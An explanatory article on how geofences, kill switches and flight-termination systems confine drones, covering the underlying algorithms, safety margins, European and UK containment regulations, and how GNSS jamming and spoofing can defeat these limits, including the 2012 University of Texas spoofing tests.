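# Geofences, Kill Switches and Time Limits on Drones and Other Autonomous Systems Under Attack

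## What it takes to confine or stop an autonomous machine

Operators of drones and other autonomous machines use technical limits to keep them from doing harm. A geofence keeps a machine inside or outside an area, a timer ends its activity after a set period, and a kill switch lets a person stop it at once. It is hard to establish by ordinary testing whether these limits still work when someone is trying to defeat them, because on a test range the satellite signals are genuine, the radio channel is clear and everyone present wants the limit to hold. Limits can also fail without an opponent. In July 2019, a 95 kg unmanned aircraft flew away from a demonstration at Goodwood in southern England and climbed to about 8,000 feet after its kill switch had no effect, according to Britain's air accident investigator (AAIB, 2021).

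### Terms

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), which governs drone flights in the EU, treats the aircraft and the equipment for controlling it remotely as one "unmanned aircraft system". A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with each other or follow a shared plan, rather than each having its own pilot.

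The Commission uses "autonomous operation" only for flights in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene. In everyday use, "autonomous" describes any machine that carries out a task without moment-by-moment steering, including a drone that follows a stored route while its pilot stands by with a stop button. The everyday sense is more useful here, but the Commission's narrower one is important because, if the pilot can't intervene, whatever confines the machine has to be on board before it leaves.

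A geofence is a boundary stored as coordinates, which the machine's software compares with its estimated position. A keep-in fence confines the machine to an area, and a keep-out fence excludes it from one, such as an airport. Geo-awareness, as a European Commission regulation defines it, is weaker. It detects a possible breach of an airspace limit and alerts the pilot, who then has to act. The regulation also divides the space around a flight into layers. The "flight geography" is the airspace in which the operator plans to fly, with limits in both time and space. It is surrounded by a contingency volume for flights that have begun to go wrong. Beyond that is a buffer on the ground to reduce the risk to bystanders if the aircraft leaves both volumes. Containment means keeping the machine inside its permitted volume even after its normal controls have failed.

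A kill switch lets a person stop a machine at once, usually by cutting its power or ending its flight. A fail-safe is the behaviour a machine falls back on when something fails. Despite the name, it is not always safe. For example, an immediate landing that would be harmless over a meadow is dangerous over a motorway. One common trigger is a lost link, when the radio or network connection between machine and operator is lost. Depending on its settings, a small drone may then hover, land, or fly back to a stored point (return-to-home).

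Most drones get their position, and often their time, from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it, and it works against both satellite signals and the operator's control link. Spoofing sends false signals that the receiver accepts as genuine, which causes the receiver to calculate the wrong position or time.

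### The chain behind a boundary and the chain behind a stop

Industrial plants have long had automatic systems that shut a process down when it leaves its safe range. *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter from Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, breaks such a system into a sensor that detects the problem, a logic unit that selects the response, and a final element, such as a valve or circuit breaker, that carries it out. A geofence has much the same anatomy, with four links:

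1. **Position.** The machine needs an estimate of where it is.
2. **Comparison.** Software checks that estimate against the stored boundary.
3. **Decision.** Software selects a response, such as a warning, a turn or a landing.
4. **Action.** Motors and control surfaces carry the response out.

Each link in the chain can fail while the others work. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) lists two basic requirements, an up-to-date database of boundaries and a reliable feed of location data. If the database is old, the software checks the aircraft's position against the wrong boundary. If the location data is false, the software finds no breach and leaves the aircraft on its course. A fault alarm need not sound, because nothing further down the chain has broken. A landing command can also be wrong for the ground below, and even a correct command won't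 work if the motors no longer respond.

Stopping a machine from outside takes five steps. Someone has to notice that the machine should stop, and then give the order. A channel has to carry the order, the machine has to act on it, and confirmation has to come back. Confirmation is easy to leave out, but without it an operator cannot tell whether an aircraft has stopped flying or only stopped transmitting.

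STPA is a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. Its manual, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), explains that authority to give an order does not guarantee that anything will carry it out. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists ways a command can fail: the controller sends it but it never arrives, it arrives but has no effect on the receiving system, or the actuator fails. False feedback can also keep a controller from sending the command. The handbook also sets out four ways a control action can itself be unsafe, and they apply well to a stop order. The order may not be given when the machine should stop, or it may be given when stopping causes harm, for instance above a crowd. It may also come too early or too late, or the stop may not last and the motors may start again.

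A chain becomes less reliable with each added link. If each of the five links works 99 times in 100, and the failures are unrelated, the whole chain works about 95 times in 100.

Those percentages are also hard to obtain, since a kill switch is normally idle. As *Concepts and Requirements* explains for shutdown systems generally, a fault in passive equipment can stay hidden until someone tests the equipment or needs it. Engineers therefore use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system cannot do its job at a given moment, and average it over the interval between tests. In the chapter's example, a fire pump has a 2% chance of not starting and then a 1% chance per hour of breaking down during a three-hour fire, so it fails in about 5% of fires. With one fire every 20 years, that comes to one unextinguished fire in 400 years.

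The calculation multiplies how often the pump is needed by how often it fails, which assumes the two are independent. That is reasonable for accidental fires but not for attacks. An arsonist who knows which week the pump is out for repair can set the fire that week, so the figure of 400 years no longer applies.

### Outsiders, owners and the machine itself

A limit on an autonomous machine may have to withstand an outsider who interferes with the machine, an owner who wants to remove the limit, or faulty or unsuitable behaviour by the machine itself. These threats need different defences.

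An outsider usually works at a distance, through the signals the machine receives, while an owner can work on the machine directly, with time and tools, and may have every legal right to it. Some limits don't stop an owner. Geo-awareness, for example, only alerts the pilot, who can ignore the alert and cross the boundary. The European Commission also exempts privately built drones from its technical requirements, which is understandable for hobbyists but lets a determined builder avoid any limit that depends on a manufacturer.

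A drone's own behaviour can take it somewhere it should not be without anyone intending harm. The cause may be a software error, an outdated map, a return-to-home route that runs through a building, or an instruction that the software carries out exactly as written when its author meant something else.

A protection against one problem may do nothing about another. Authentication on the command link lets the drone reject orders without the right cryptographic key. This is a good defence against a stranger with a transmitter, but it does not stop the owner, who holds the key, and it does not help if the autopilot software has frozen and no longer processes orders.

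### Safety and security

Engineers usually call protection against accidents safety and protection against deliberate attack security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, also distinguish the two by intent, and count malicious insiders among the attackers. By that test, outsiders and hostile owners are security problems, while a machine's own misbehaviour is a safety problem. A single incident can still involve both, as in their example of an attacker who hijacks a self-driving vehicle and causes a crash.

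Their simplest illustration is a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob repeats the computation, and if the numbers differ he knows the message has changed. This works very well against noise but is worthless against a person who alters the message, because that person can compute a new checksum to match. To detect tampering, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key the intruder doesn't have. So a check with an excellent record against accidents may offer no protection against a forger, and more testing with random noise would never reveal this weakness.

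Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, compared designing secure protocols to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted this with "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random. The same distinction applies to geofences. Ordinary satellite positioning errors have no particular direction, so a designer can allow for them by drawing the fence a little inside the real limit. A spoofer can push the position in one direction until the error exceeds whatever margin the designer chose. The attacker also needs to defeat only one part of the system, and will choose the weakest part within reach.

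Driscoll (2016), a Honeywell engineer, argued in *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, that the gap between accidental faults and attacks is small where the permitted failure rate is around one in ten million or lower. Designers of such systems must already allow for combinations of faults as bad as anything an attacker could arrange. He made one exception, for coordinated attacks on components that are independent of each other. This is a large exception, since a military opponent would be expected to try coordinated attacks. His point is fair for the most demanding safety work, but it offers little reassurance about small drones. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) notes that limits on size, weight and power restrict the use of conventional security measures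 from larger systems.

Probability is still useful against an intelligent opponent. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) point out in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that the owner of a system still does not know when the next successful attack will come and has to reason about that uncertainty. But an opponent changes how failures are spread over time. Once attackers find a hole, they may use it intensively until someone closes it, so a long quiet period is weak evidence of what will happen in the month after the discovery.

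### Common-cause failure

The usual remedy for an unreliable safeguard is to add a second one, but this helps less if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose a geofence and a backup each fail once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands (1/100 × 1/100). But if both rely on the same position signal, and a false position causes all their failures, they fail together once in 100 demands and the backup adds no protection.

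This is a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once because they share a component, a signal or an assumption. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) traces concern about such failures to a 1975 reactor safety study and notes that they can defeat the redundancy built into critical systems. In a separate notice, the commission cited the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as an example of an event involving common-cause failures.

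Littlewood and Strigini give the general formula, which they apply to pairs of intrusion detectors:

P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average failure probabilities of the two safeguards. The θ terms are their failure probabilities in each situation, and the covariance measures how far the situations that make one more likely to fail also make the other more likely to fail. In the example above, each safeguard always fails in the one situation in 100 where the position is false, and never fails otherwise. The product is 0.0001 and the covariance is 0.0099, so the shared signal adds 99 times the joint risk a designer would calculate by multiplying. Even if only a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause, the pair fails about 11 times in 10,000 demands instead of once.

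Littlewood and Strigini consider claims that failures are independent hard to justify and rarely, if ever, correct. In experiments with programs written separately to do the same job, failures were strongly correlated, but the combined systems were still much more reliable on average than single programs. A second safeguard is therefore usually worth having, even when the pair fails much more often than the product of their separate failure rates.

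The averages in the formula depend on how often each situation arises, and during an attack the attacker controls that frequency. "Once in 100" is how often a false position occurs by chance. Someone who can produce a false position at will can raise the failure rate of both safeguards to nearly 100 in 100, even though neither is less reliable by its designer's measure.

According to Sharifi and colleagues, most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow a route, enforce a geofence and return home. One false signal can mislead all three functions at once, so return-to-home is not an independent backup for a drone that has strayed. Testing each function separately would not expose this weakness, because each would pass. For reactors, the NRC similarly holds that when one of several redundant components fails, showing that the others still work does not remove the suspicion of a common cause.

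A second safeguard helps if it fails in different circumstances from the first. Littlewood and Strigini call the most deliberate version "tailored diversity", in which each layer is especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. For a geofence, that means having some evidence of position that does not come from the same satellites. Adding more drones or more receivers of the same kind does not provide this. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) shows that drones which check their positions only against each other can miss an error common to all of them, and that an independent reference restores their ability to detect it.

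## How a geofence works and how its reliability is shown

Engineers can check one of the four links in a geofence's chain, the comparison of position and boundary, much more thoroughly than the others because it is geometry. They can prove that a program makes this comparison correctly for every possible position. They can test braking, wind and radio reception only in the conditions they think of, so the evidence for the links that depend on these is weaker.

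### The stored boundary

A typical geofence is a polygon with a minimum and a maximum height, which together define a block of airspace with vertical sides. The operator or a database supplier stores the polygon's corners as latitudes and longitudes. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* notes that a database entry can also include the hours when flights are allowed. Enforcing a fence with permitted hours requires the correct time as well as the correct position.

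Circles and spheres need less computation because the software only compares the drone's distance from the centre with the radius. But a circle drawn around an L-shaped site either includes neighbouring land or leaves part of the site unprotected.

The exact position of a polygon geofence's edges depends on the map projection, because the Earth is curved and a straight line between two corners on one flat map is a slightly different line on another. *Map Projection Induced Variations in Locations of Polygon Geofence Edges* (Neeley and Narkawicz, 2017) calculates the size of this effect for two NASA geofencing systems, which project the fence onto a flat plane touching the Earth. If the corners lie within one nautical mile (1,852 m) of the point of contact, the straight edge differs from the shortest path over a spherical Earth by at most a tenth of a millimetre, measured on the plane. The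 difference grows with distance from that point, so it is negligible for a farm but may need checking for a very large fence.

### Inside or outside

The software then checks whether the drone is inside the polygon. One method, ray casting, draws a line from the drone in any direction and counts how many edges the line crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside.

Another method computes a winding number, which shows whether the boundary goes around the drone. Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, in *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, describe the version in PolyCARP, NASA's software library for geofences and similar problems. It works in four steps:

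1. Put the drone at the origin of a coordinate system, so that the two axes divide the plane into four quadrants.
2. Find the quadrant of each corner of the polygon.
3. Go around the polygon edge by edge. An edge scores 0 if both ends are in the same quadrant, +1 or −1 if they are in neighbouring quadrants, and +2 or −2 if they are in opposite ones. Anticlockwise movement is positive.
4. Add up the scores. If the total is 0, the drone is outside. Otherwise it is inside.

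For a drone in the middle of a square, each corner is in a different quadrant and each edge scores +1, for a total of 4. If the drone is well to the west of the square, the corners occupy only two quadrants. Two edges score 0, one scores +1 and one scores −1, so the total is 0. The test also compares the drone's height with the upper and lower limits.

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, which can put a corner in the wrong quadrant. Moscato and colleagues found a point less than a trillionth of a unit from an edge for which exact arithmetic gives 0 (outside) and the computer gives 4 (inside). An error that close to the edge is harmless in practice, but the score of a single edge can also be wrong when the drone is far from it. The team suspected that errors in different edges then cancel out, but knew of no proof.

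Their solution was to have the program return a warning instead of an answer when rounding error could make the answer wrong. The original code checks only whether a number is positive or negative. The new code returns the warning unless the number is positive or negative by more than the largest possible rounding error. The drone's designer still has to decide what the aircraft should do with that warning.

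### Crossing an edge

Geofence software has to check the path between a drone's positions as well as the positions themselves. A drone flying at 20 m/s that checks its position once per second can cut across a corner of a forbidden area between two checks, even though both positions are on the permitted side.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, set out such a check for an unmanned helicopter operated by DLR, the German Aerospace Center. The software draws a line from the previous position to the current one and calculates where it would meet the line through a fence edge. If the two lines are y = m₁x + b₁ and y = m₂x + b₂, they meet at

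x = (b₂ − b₁) / (m₁ − m₂)

The aircraft has crossed the fence if this point lies both on the stretch it has just flown and between the two corners of the edge. The hardware checked all 12 edges of the helicopter's fence at the same time.

This check detects a crossing after it has happened. To prevent one, the software has to project the path forward. It can solve directly for where the path meets the boundary, whereas testing the expected position one second ahead, two seconds ahead and so on might again miss a brief violation between two steps. According to NASA's *PolyCARP* page, the library can detect that a trajectory will soon enter a polygon and suggest manoeuvres to avoid it.

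### The response

The mildest response is a warning, which leaves the pilot to act. Braking, hovering and turning back let the flight continue afterwards, but they need a working autopilot, and an ordinary fixed-wing aircraft can't hover. Landing ends the flight under control, but on whatever is below. Cutting power to the motors depends least on the rest of the aircraft working, but is the most dangerous response for anyone underneath.

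Designers often combine several geofence responses. In the simulations for *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing*, the drone changed heading when it was about to enter a restricted area. If the user overrode the change, the drone made an emergency landing before reaching the boundary.

### How much room a drone needs

Every response takes time and distance, so it has to begin before the drone reaches the limit. For a drone that brakes in a straight line, the margin has three parts. During the reaction time t, the drone continues at its speed v and covers v·t. It then slows down at a constant rate a. Since a drone braking from speed v to a standstill takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, it covers v²/(2a). Finally, the drone may be closer to the fence than it calculates, by up to the position error e. The total is

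d = v·t + v²/(2a) + e

With a reaction time of 1 s, braking of 4 m/s² and a position error of 10 m, a drone flying at 10 m/s needs a margin of 10 + 12.5 + 10 = 32.5 m. At 20 m/s it needs 20 + 50 + 10 = 80 m. Doubling the speed doubles the reaction distance but quadruples the braking distance.

Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, a planning tool that follows a guide from the German aviation authority, refines the same formula by using several separate allowances for position errors and calculating braking from the drone's maximum tilt angle, φ. A multirotor brakes by tilting backwards. If its rotors still support its weight while it tilts, the horizontal part of their thrust slows it at g·tan φ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Braking at 4 m/s² corresponds to a tilt of about 22 degrees.

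Wind and weak brakes have a large effect. The table keeps the reaction time at 1 s and the position error at 10 m.

| Situation | Speed over the ground | Braking | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow flight | 10 m/s | 4 m/s² | 32.5 m |
| Fast flight | 20 m/s | 4 m/s² | 80 m |
| Fast flight, wind adds 5 m/s | 25 m/s | 4 m/s² | 113 m |
| Fast flight, half the braking | 20 m/s | 2 m/s² | 130 m |
| Both | 25 m/s | 2 m/s² | 191 m |

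The last two effects tend to occur together, because a drone with the wind behind it has to use part of its tilt to resist it. Slow software also adds to the distance. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing* found that detecting a violation took about 0.27 s on a drone costing less than $500. A drone flying at 20 m/s travels more than 5 m in that time.

These distances limit where a keep-in fence is useful. A drone that needs 80 m on each side when flying at 20 m/s has no room to fly at that speed on a site 160 m wide. It has to slow down, or the operator has to accept that it may overshoot.

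If the response is to cut power, the drone falls instead of braking. Ignoring air resistance, a drone at height h with horizontal speed v takes √(2h/g) seconds to reach the ground and moves forward v·√(2h/g) in that time. From 120 m at 20 m/s, that is about 99 m. A parachute softens the impact but slows the fall, so the drone drifts in the wind for longer. At a descent rate of 5 m/s from the same height, a 10 m/s wind carries it 240 m.

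The formula treats e as a known maximum, which a spoofer can exceed.

### What a proof covers

A formal proof covers every possible input, which testing cannot do. NASA's researchers used the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to show that PolyCARP's winding-number method always agrees with a second point-in-polygon algorithm. They did not prove the method correct from a basic definition of "inside", which would have required formalising a good deal of topology. Moscato and colleagues then verified their version in the programming language C, which returns either the answer that exact arithmetic would give or a warning.

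Proofs often concern a mathematical model, and the code in the aircraft may differ from it. *The MINERVA Software Development Process*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, describes how NASA compares the model and the code to check that they behave similarly. This comparison is good evidence, but weaker than a proof about the code itself.

Even a perfect proof about the geofence code assumes that the code receives the true position and the correct corners of the fence, so it offers no protection against false location data or a faulty database.

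A runtime monitor can test some of these assumptions in flight. It is a separate program or device that compares the aircraft's behaviour and sensor readings with a list of rules. Baumeister and colleagues wrote their rules in RTLola, a language for writing monitors, and turned them into a circuit on a programmable chip that shares no processor or memory with the flight controls. Engineers can calculate the monitor's maximum memory and power use beforehand, so it should not run out of either during the flight.

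The team replayed recordings from earlier flights through the real control computer and the monitor. In one recording, the helicopter crossed its fence 12 times, and the monitor detected all of them. The monitor could not influence the aircraft in this set-up, so the test measured only detection.

A second recording is more informative about position. Someone pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed backyard, and signals reflected from the enclosure caused errors of up to 1.5 m/s in its GPS speed. The monitor recorded 113 violations of its rules for GPS data, and 36 more because the GPS and the motion sensors disagreed. Many of these alarms had the same cause, but a designer might still hesitate to connect such a monitor to a power cut-off, because it would have cut the power when no one was attacking the aircraft.

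The monitor can also have faults. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Kohn (2026), in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams*, studied monitors that track an unlimited number of nearby aircraft. They showed that no procedure can determine for every set of rules whether the monitor will run without errors. They instead use a check that accepts only rules it can show to be safe, so it rejects some that would have worked.

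### A second device with the power to end the flight

Many commercial drones run the geofence on the same processor as the autopilot, so if the autopilot freezes, the geofence does too. Independent containment puts the geofence in a second device that can end the flight without the autopilot. To be fully independent, the device needs its own position sensors, processor and power supply, and its own connection to whatever stops the aircraft.

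NASA's Langley Research Center built a prototype called Safeguard on this principle. Young, Dill and colleagues, in *SAFEGUARD*, explain that the idea is to have a very simple system constrain a complex one that would be difficult and expensive to certify. Safeguard does not navigate or plan. It only works out where the drone is in relation to three boundaries:

- The **hard boundary** is the limit that the drone must never cross.
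- The **terminate boundary** lies inside it, at the greatest distance the drone could travel after a command to end the flight.
- The **warning boundary** lies further inside. Its distance is adjustable, and leaves the autopilot time to turn away.

Safeguard recalculates the two inner boundaries during the flight, so they move further in when the drone speeds up. Its warning output normally goes to the autopilot, and its terminate output goes to a separate mechanism that can cut the motors or open a parachute.

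The developers also tried to remove other single points of failure. Safeguard uses both ray casting and winding numbers to detect violations, and they verified the detection algorithms in PVS. They wrote the software to a NASA standard for uncrewed space missions and processed the boundary data according to standards for airliner navigation data. They also added a network of small radio transmitters on the ground, which gives the device a second source of position that does not depend on satellites, but only where the transmitters have been installed.

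In the first set of flights that Young and colleagues reported, Safeguard only monitored an eight-rotor drone as it repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangular area on the Langley campus. Safeguard produced no false alarms and missed no crossings. In the second set, Safeguard's outputs were connected, and the drone flew along a road at 8 m/s and a height of 30 m, on a route deliberately planned to enter a forbidden zone above a junction. The drone approached the zone three times before the flight ended, and each time the warning made it stop and back away.

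The researchers then simulated an autopilot failure on the same route. The autopilot did not respond to the warning and flew on towards the junction. At the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggered a landing, and the drone stayed out of the forbidden zone.

This is the most useful of the tests, because an ordinary geofence would have failed with the autopilot. An important limit is that in many flights the researchers landed the aircraft to avoid wrecking it, whereas an operational system might cut the power. Such flights test the decision to stop but show little about how far a drone travels once its motors are off. Young and colleagues were still refining their estimate of that distance, and wind was one of the problems they hadn't solved. They were considering whether to assume the worst wind in the forecast or not take off above a certain wind speed.

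Safeguard's designers also listed resistance to interference among their design criteria, but had not yet confirmed it in tests. Flights close to buildings tested Safeguard with poor GPS reception but not with deliberately false signals. Their NASA colleagues Neeley and Narkawicz described Safeguard as designed to be reliable, but not necessarily guaranteed to be.

### What European and British regulators require

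Regulators must decide from this kind of evidence whether to allow a flight. Many European authorities use the specific operations risk assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024) moved containment to step 8 of the assessment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted this version in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The target in SORA v2.5 for people on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours.

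The operator first works out who could be at risk if the drone flew away. The relevant area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, but at least 5 km and at most 35 km. The required level of containment (low, medium or high) depends on the drone's size and speed, the number of people in that area, and how much assurance the operation already has against loss of control.

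For example, take a drone up to 3 m across, with one of the two lowest levels of assurance and no credit for people sheltering in buildings. Low containment is enough if the surrounding area has fewer than 500 people per square kilometre and no large outdoor crowds nearby. The drone needs medium containment for densities up to 5,000 people per square kilometre and high containment for densities up to 50,000. Above that, the operator can't use this procedure without changing the operation.

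The British regulator, the CAA, publishes the criteria for each level in its containment requirements (*COR*). The "operational volume" in the table is the planned flight area plus the contingency volume around it.

| Level | Leaving the operational volume | Leaving the ground risk buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No probable single failure may cause it, or the probability must be below 1 in 1,000 per flight hour | No separate criterion |
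| Medium | Same as low | No single failure may cause it, and critical software must meet a standard the regulator accepts |
| High | No remote single failure may cause it, or the probability must be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour | Same as medium |

A "probable" failure is one the designer expects at least once in the life of a drone. A "remote" failure is unlikely in the life of a single drone but likely to occur several times across all drones of the type. At every level, the operator must begin ending the flight as soon as the drone leaves the operational volume.

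The basic ground buffer is as wide as the operational volume is high. By the calculation for a falling drone, one that loses power at 120 m lands within this buffer if it was flying at up to about 24 m/s. The UK CAA warns that the buffer may be too narrow for fixed-wing drones or those with parachutes. At the medium and high containment levels, the operator must also account for weather and for how the drone behaves once the containment measure activates.

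A fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year and only just meets the low criterion of one exit per 1,000 flight hours would leave its operational volume about ten times a year. *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), by the Dutch drone operators' group DCRO, quotes the assumption in JARUS's explanatory note that the means of ending the flight then fails one time in ten. On that assumption, the fleet would have about one prolonged flyaway a year.

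A fleet needs to fly about 3,000 hours without an exit to show with 95% confidence that it exits less than once per 1,000 hours, and about 30,000 hours to show less than once per 10,000. A small manufacturer is unlikely to have that record for a new design, so the alternative, an argument about single failures, is attractive. The strength of that argument depends on who checks it. For low assurance, EASA generally accepts the applicant's declaration. When an operator claims high containment, the national authority should require a drone whose design EASA has verified.

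DCRO considers the rules excessive. Unmanned Airspace's *Dutch RPAS association finds flyaway risk is significantly less than previously accepted* reports that the group relies partly on data from the manufacturer DJI, including data on 5.4 million flights with one of its products. DCRO argues that a flight termination system can make a drone less safe, because the system is more likely to fail than the drone is to leave its area.

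That comparison mixes two kinds of failure. A termination system that doesn't work when needed leaves the drone no worse off than having none, apart from the extra weight. A system that activates by mistake can bring down a healthy aircraft, and if this happens more often than real flyaways, DCRO is right. The rate of false activations is therefore what matters, and the group's comparison of overall failure rates doesn't establish it. Its flight data also come from ordinary operations, so they provide little evidence about drones under attack.

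### EASA's design rule

EASA has a separate design rule for containment, Light-UAS.2511. Its basic part, reproduced in the UK CAA's *UK Means of Compliance with SC Light UAS Medium Risk*, requires that no probable failure of the drone or of an external system supporting it take the drone outside the operational volume. A stricter part applies where the neighbouring area is at much greater risk than the area of the flight. According to sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (2021), the applicant must then show that the probability of leaving the volume is acceptable given the harm that could follow. The rule does not set a numerical limit for that probability.

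EASA's draft guidance proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000 per flight hour. An industry group, the Alliance for New Mobility Europe, objected that neither the rule nor SORA as then published contained this figure. EASA partly accepted the comments and said it had designed the guidance around a termination system with a failure probability of 1 in 100 per flight hour. If the two failures are independent, there would be roughly one uncontrolled departure in a million one-hour flights.

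EASA published the final guidance in May 2022. Manufacturers can use another approach if they get a design verification report from EASA, as sUAS News' *EASA publishes AMC for “enhanced containment” provisions* (2022) explains. Europe now also has a standard for testing keep-in fences, EN 4709-005:2025, which iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* (2025) lists with a companion standard for flight termination systems.

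### The pending US rule

The United States has not finished Part 108, its equivalent rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration published a proposal on August 7, 2025, almost a year after its deadline. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the final version had been under White House review since July 10, 2026, and was still there on December 3, four days before it was due. The agency had reopened public comments in January on when manned aircraft must give way to drones and how aircraft should make themselves electronically visible. Until the agency issues the final rule, Part 108 has no settled containment requirement to compare with the European criteria.

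### Whether the criteria cover deliberate interference

EASA's version of SORA expressly excludes security from its scope. National authorities may consider cybersecurity separately, but a drone can pass the containment step without anyone assessing the risk of an attack. JARUS's record of changes mentions a cyber annex in its 2021 internal draft, but the list of SORA documents that EASA adopted in 2025 doesn't include one.

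The numbers also assume that no one is attacking the drone. SORA treats the direction and duration of a flyaway as random, and so uses the average population density of the surrounding area. This makes sense for a broken autopilot, but someone who controls a drone's apparent position may be able to influence where it goes, and would have no reason to choose an area of average density. Multiplying the chance of an exit by the chance that termination fails likewise makes sense only if the two are independent, and one false signal could cause both.

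Some of the criteria still help against attack. The single-failure rules cover external systems that support the flight, which for most drones include satellite navigation, so a designer who has planned for a complete loss of GPS is already partly prepared for jamming. A false signal is harder to fit into the rules, because the receiver appears to be working normally. An assessor could count it as a failure of an external system, but the examples in the UK CAA's guidance on outside hazards point towards natural and accidental causes: hail, ice, snow, birds, lightning and strong electromagnetic fields.

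The UK CAA accepts four ways of keeping a drone within its ground buffer: an independent termination system, a second emergency flight control system, a monitor that responds to critical failures, and a tether. The first three generally need sensors to detect that something is wrong, and if those sensors rely on the same satellites as the autopilot, they can report the same false position. A tether restrains the drone whatever position its receiver reports, but it is practical only for flights that can stay within a cable's length of the ground.

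## Jamming and spoofing: when the machine does not know where it is

Most small drones calculate their position from the signals of satellites about 20,000 km away. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time. The receiver works out how long each signal took to arrive and converts that into a distance. It needs at least four satellites because it must solve for three coordinates and its own clock error. Radio waves travel about 300 m in a millionth of a second, so even a tiny timing error can make the calculated position badly wrong.

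Satellite navigation signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground. A much closer transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or replace them with false ones (spoofing). The *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, treats spoofing as the greater safety risk. A crew usually notices jamming at once because the receiver stops giving a position, but a spoofed receiver may keep reporting a false one without any warning in the cockpit.

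Spoofing works because most civil satellite signals carry no proof of origin. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explained why at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in July 2012. The designers of GPS decided in 1973 to give it a military signal, which the United States later encrypted, and an open signal for everyone else. Any company can use the open signal's published specification to build a receiver, but it also shows spoofers what to imitate. Humphreys compared the signal to Monopoly money, which has a detailed design but no protection against forgery.

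Drone makers rely on this signal anyway because it is hard to replace. The US government deliberately degraded the signal until 2000. When it stopped, errors shrank from the size of a football field to the size of a small room. GPS also works in all weather and, unlike a drone's other sensors, does not drift.

### How a false position defeats a fence

Whether a fence works correctly depends on where the drone is and where its receiver places it. The table shows the four cases for a keep-in fence.

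| | Reported inside | Reported outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly inside** | Correct: the flight continues | Triggers wrongly: the drone turns, lands or cuts its motors although it is where it should be |
| **Truly outside** | Fails open: the software finds no breach and the drone flies on | Correct alarm, but a turn back towards the area may go the wrong way if the position is false |

For a keep-out fence, the position errors that cause each failure are reversed, so the fence fails open when the drone is inside the forbidden area but its receiver reports a position outside it.

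The autopilot's normal position correction can cause the "fails open" case. Suppose a drone is hovering at the centre of its permitted area, 80 m from the boundary, and its reported position shifts 100 m east. The autopilot flies 100 m west to correct the apparent error. The reported position is now back at the centre, but the drone is 20 m outside the fence.

The table has no column for jamming because a jammed receiver reports no position. The outcome depends on the fail-safe the designer chose for that case.

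### The Texas tests

The best public evidence that someone can take over a drone by feeding it a false position comes from tests by Humphreys's laboratory in 2012. At the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, the team took its own drone to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on June 19. The drone was a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter about 1.5 m long, of a type that police forces used. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that the team tested it exactly as the manufacturer sold it.

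The helicopter was hovering at 50 or 60 feet (the team's two accounts differ) when the researchers, about half a mile away, made its receiver report that it was rising. The autopilot put the helicopter into a dive, and a safety pilot took over when it was about 10 feet above the ground to prevent a crash. In this and other tests, the team showed short-term control in all three dimensions.

The drone relied on an altimeter, a magnetic compass and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, as well as GPS. Its receiver also ran a standard integrity check, which discards satellite signals that disagree with the rest. This check guards against accidental faults and works well when a single satellite develops one. In the test it found nothing, because the false signals all agreed with each other.

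The team's fuller analysis, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014), counts a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate its estimates of position and velocity. In the field test, the spoofer captured the drone but gained only "rudimentary control", and it caused navigation errors from which the drone could not recover. Shepard and colleagues had written in 2012 that steering a drone precisely is difficult for a spoofer, though making it crash is not. This difficulty limits what a thief could do with someone else's drone, but it is less reassuring about containment, because a drone that leaves its permitted area has escaped the geofence wherever it ends up.

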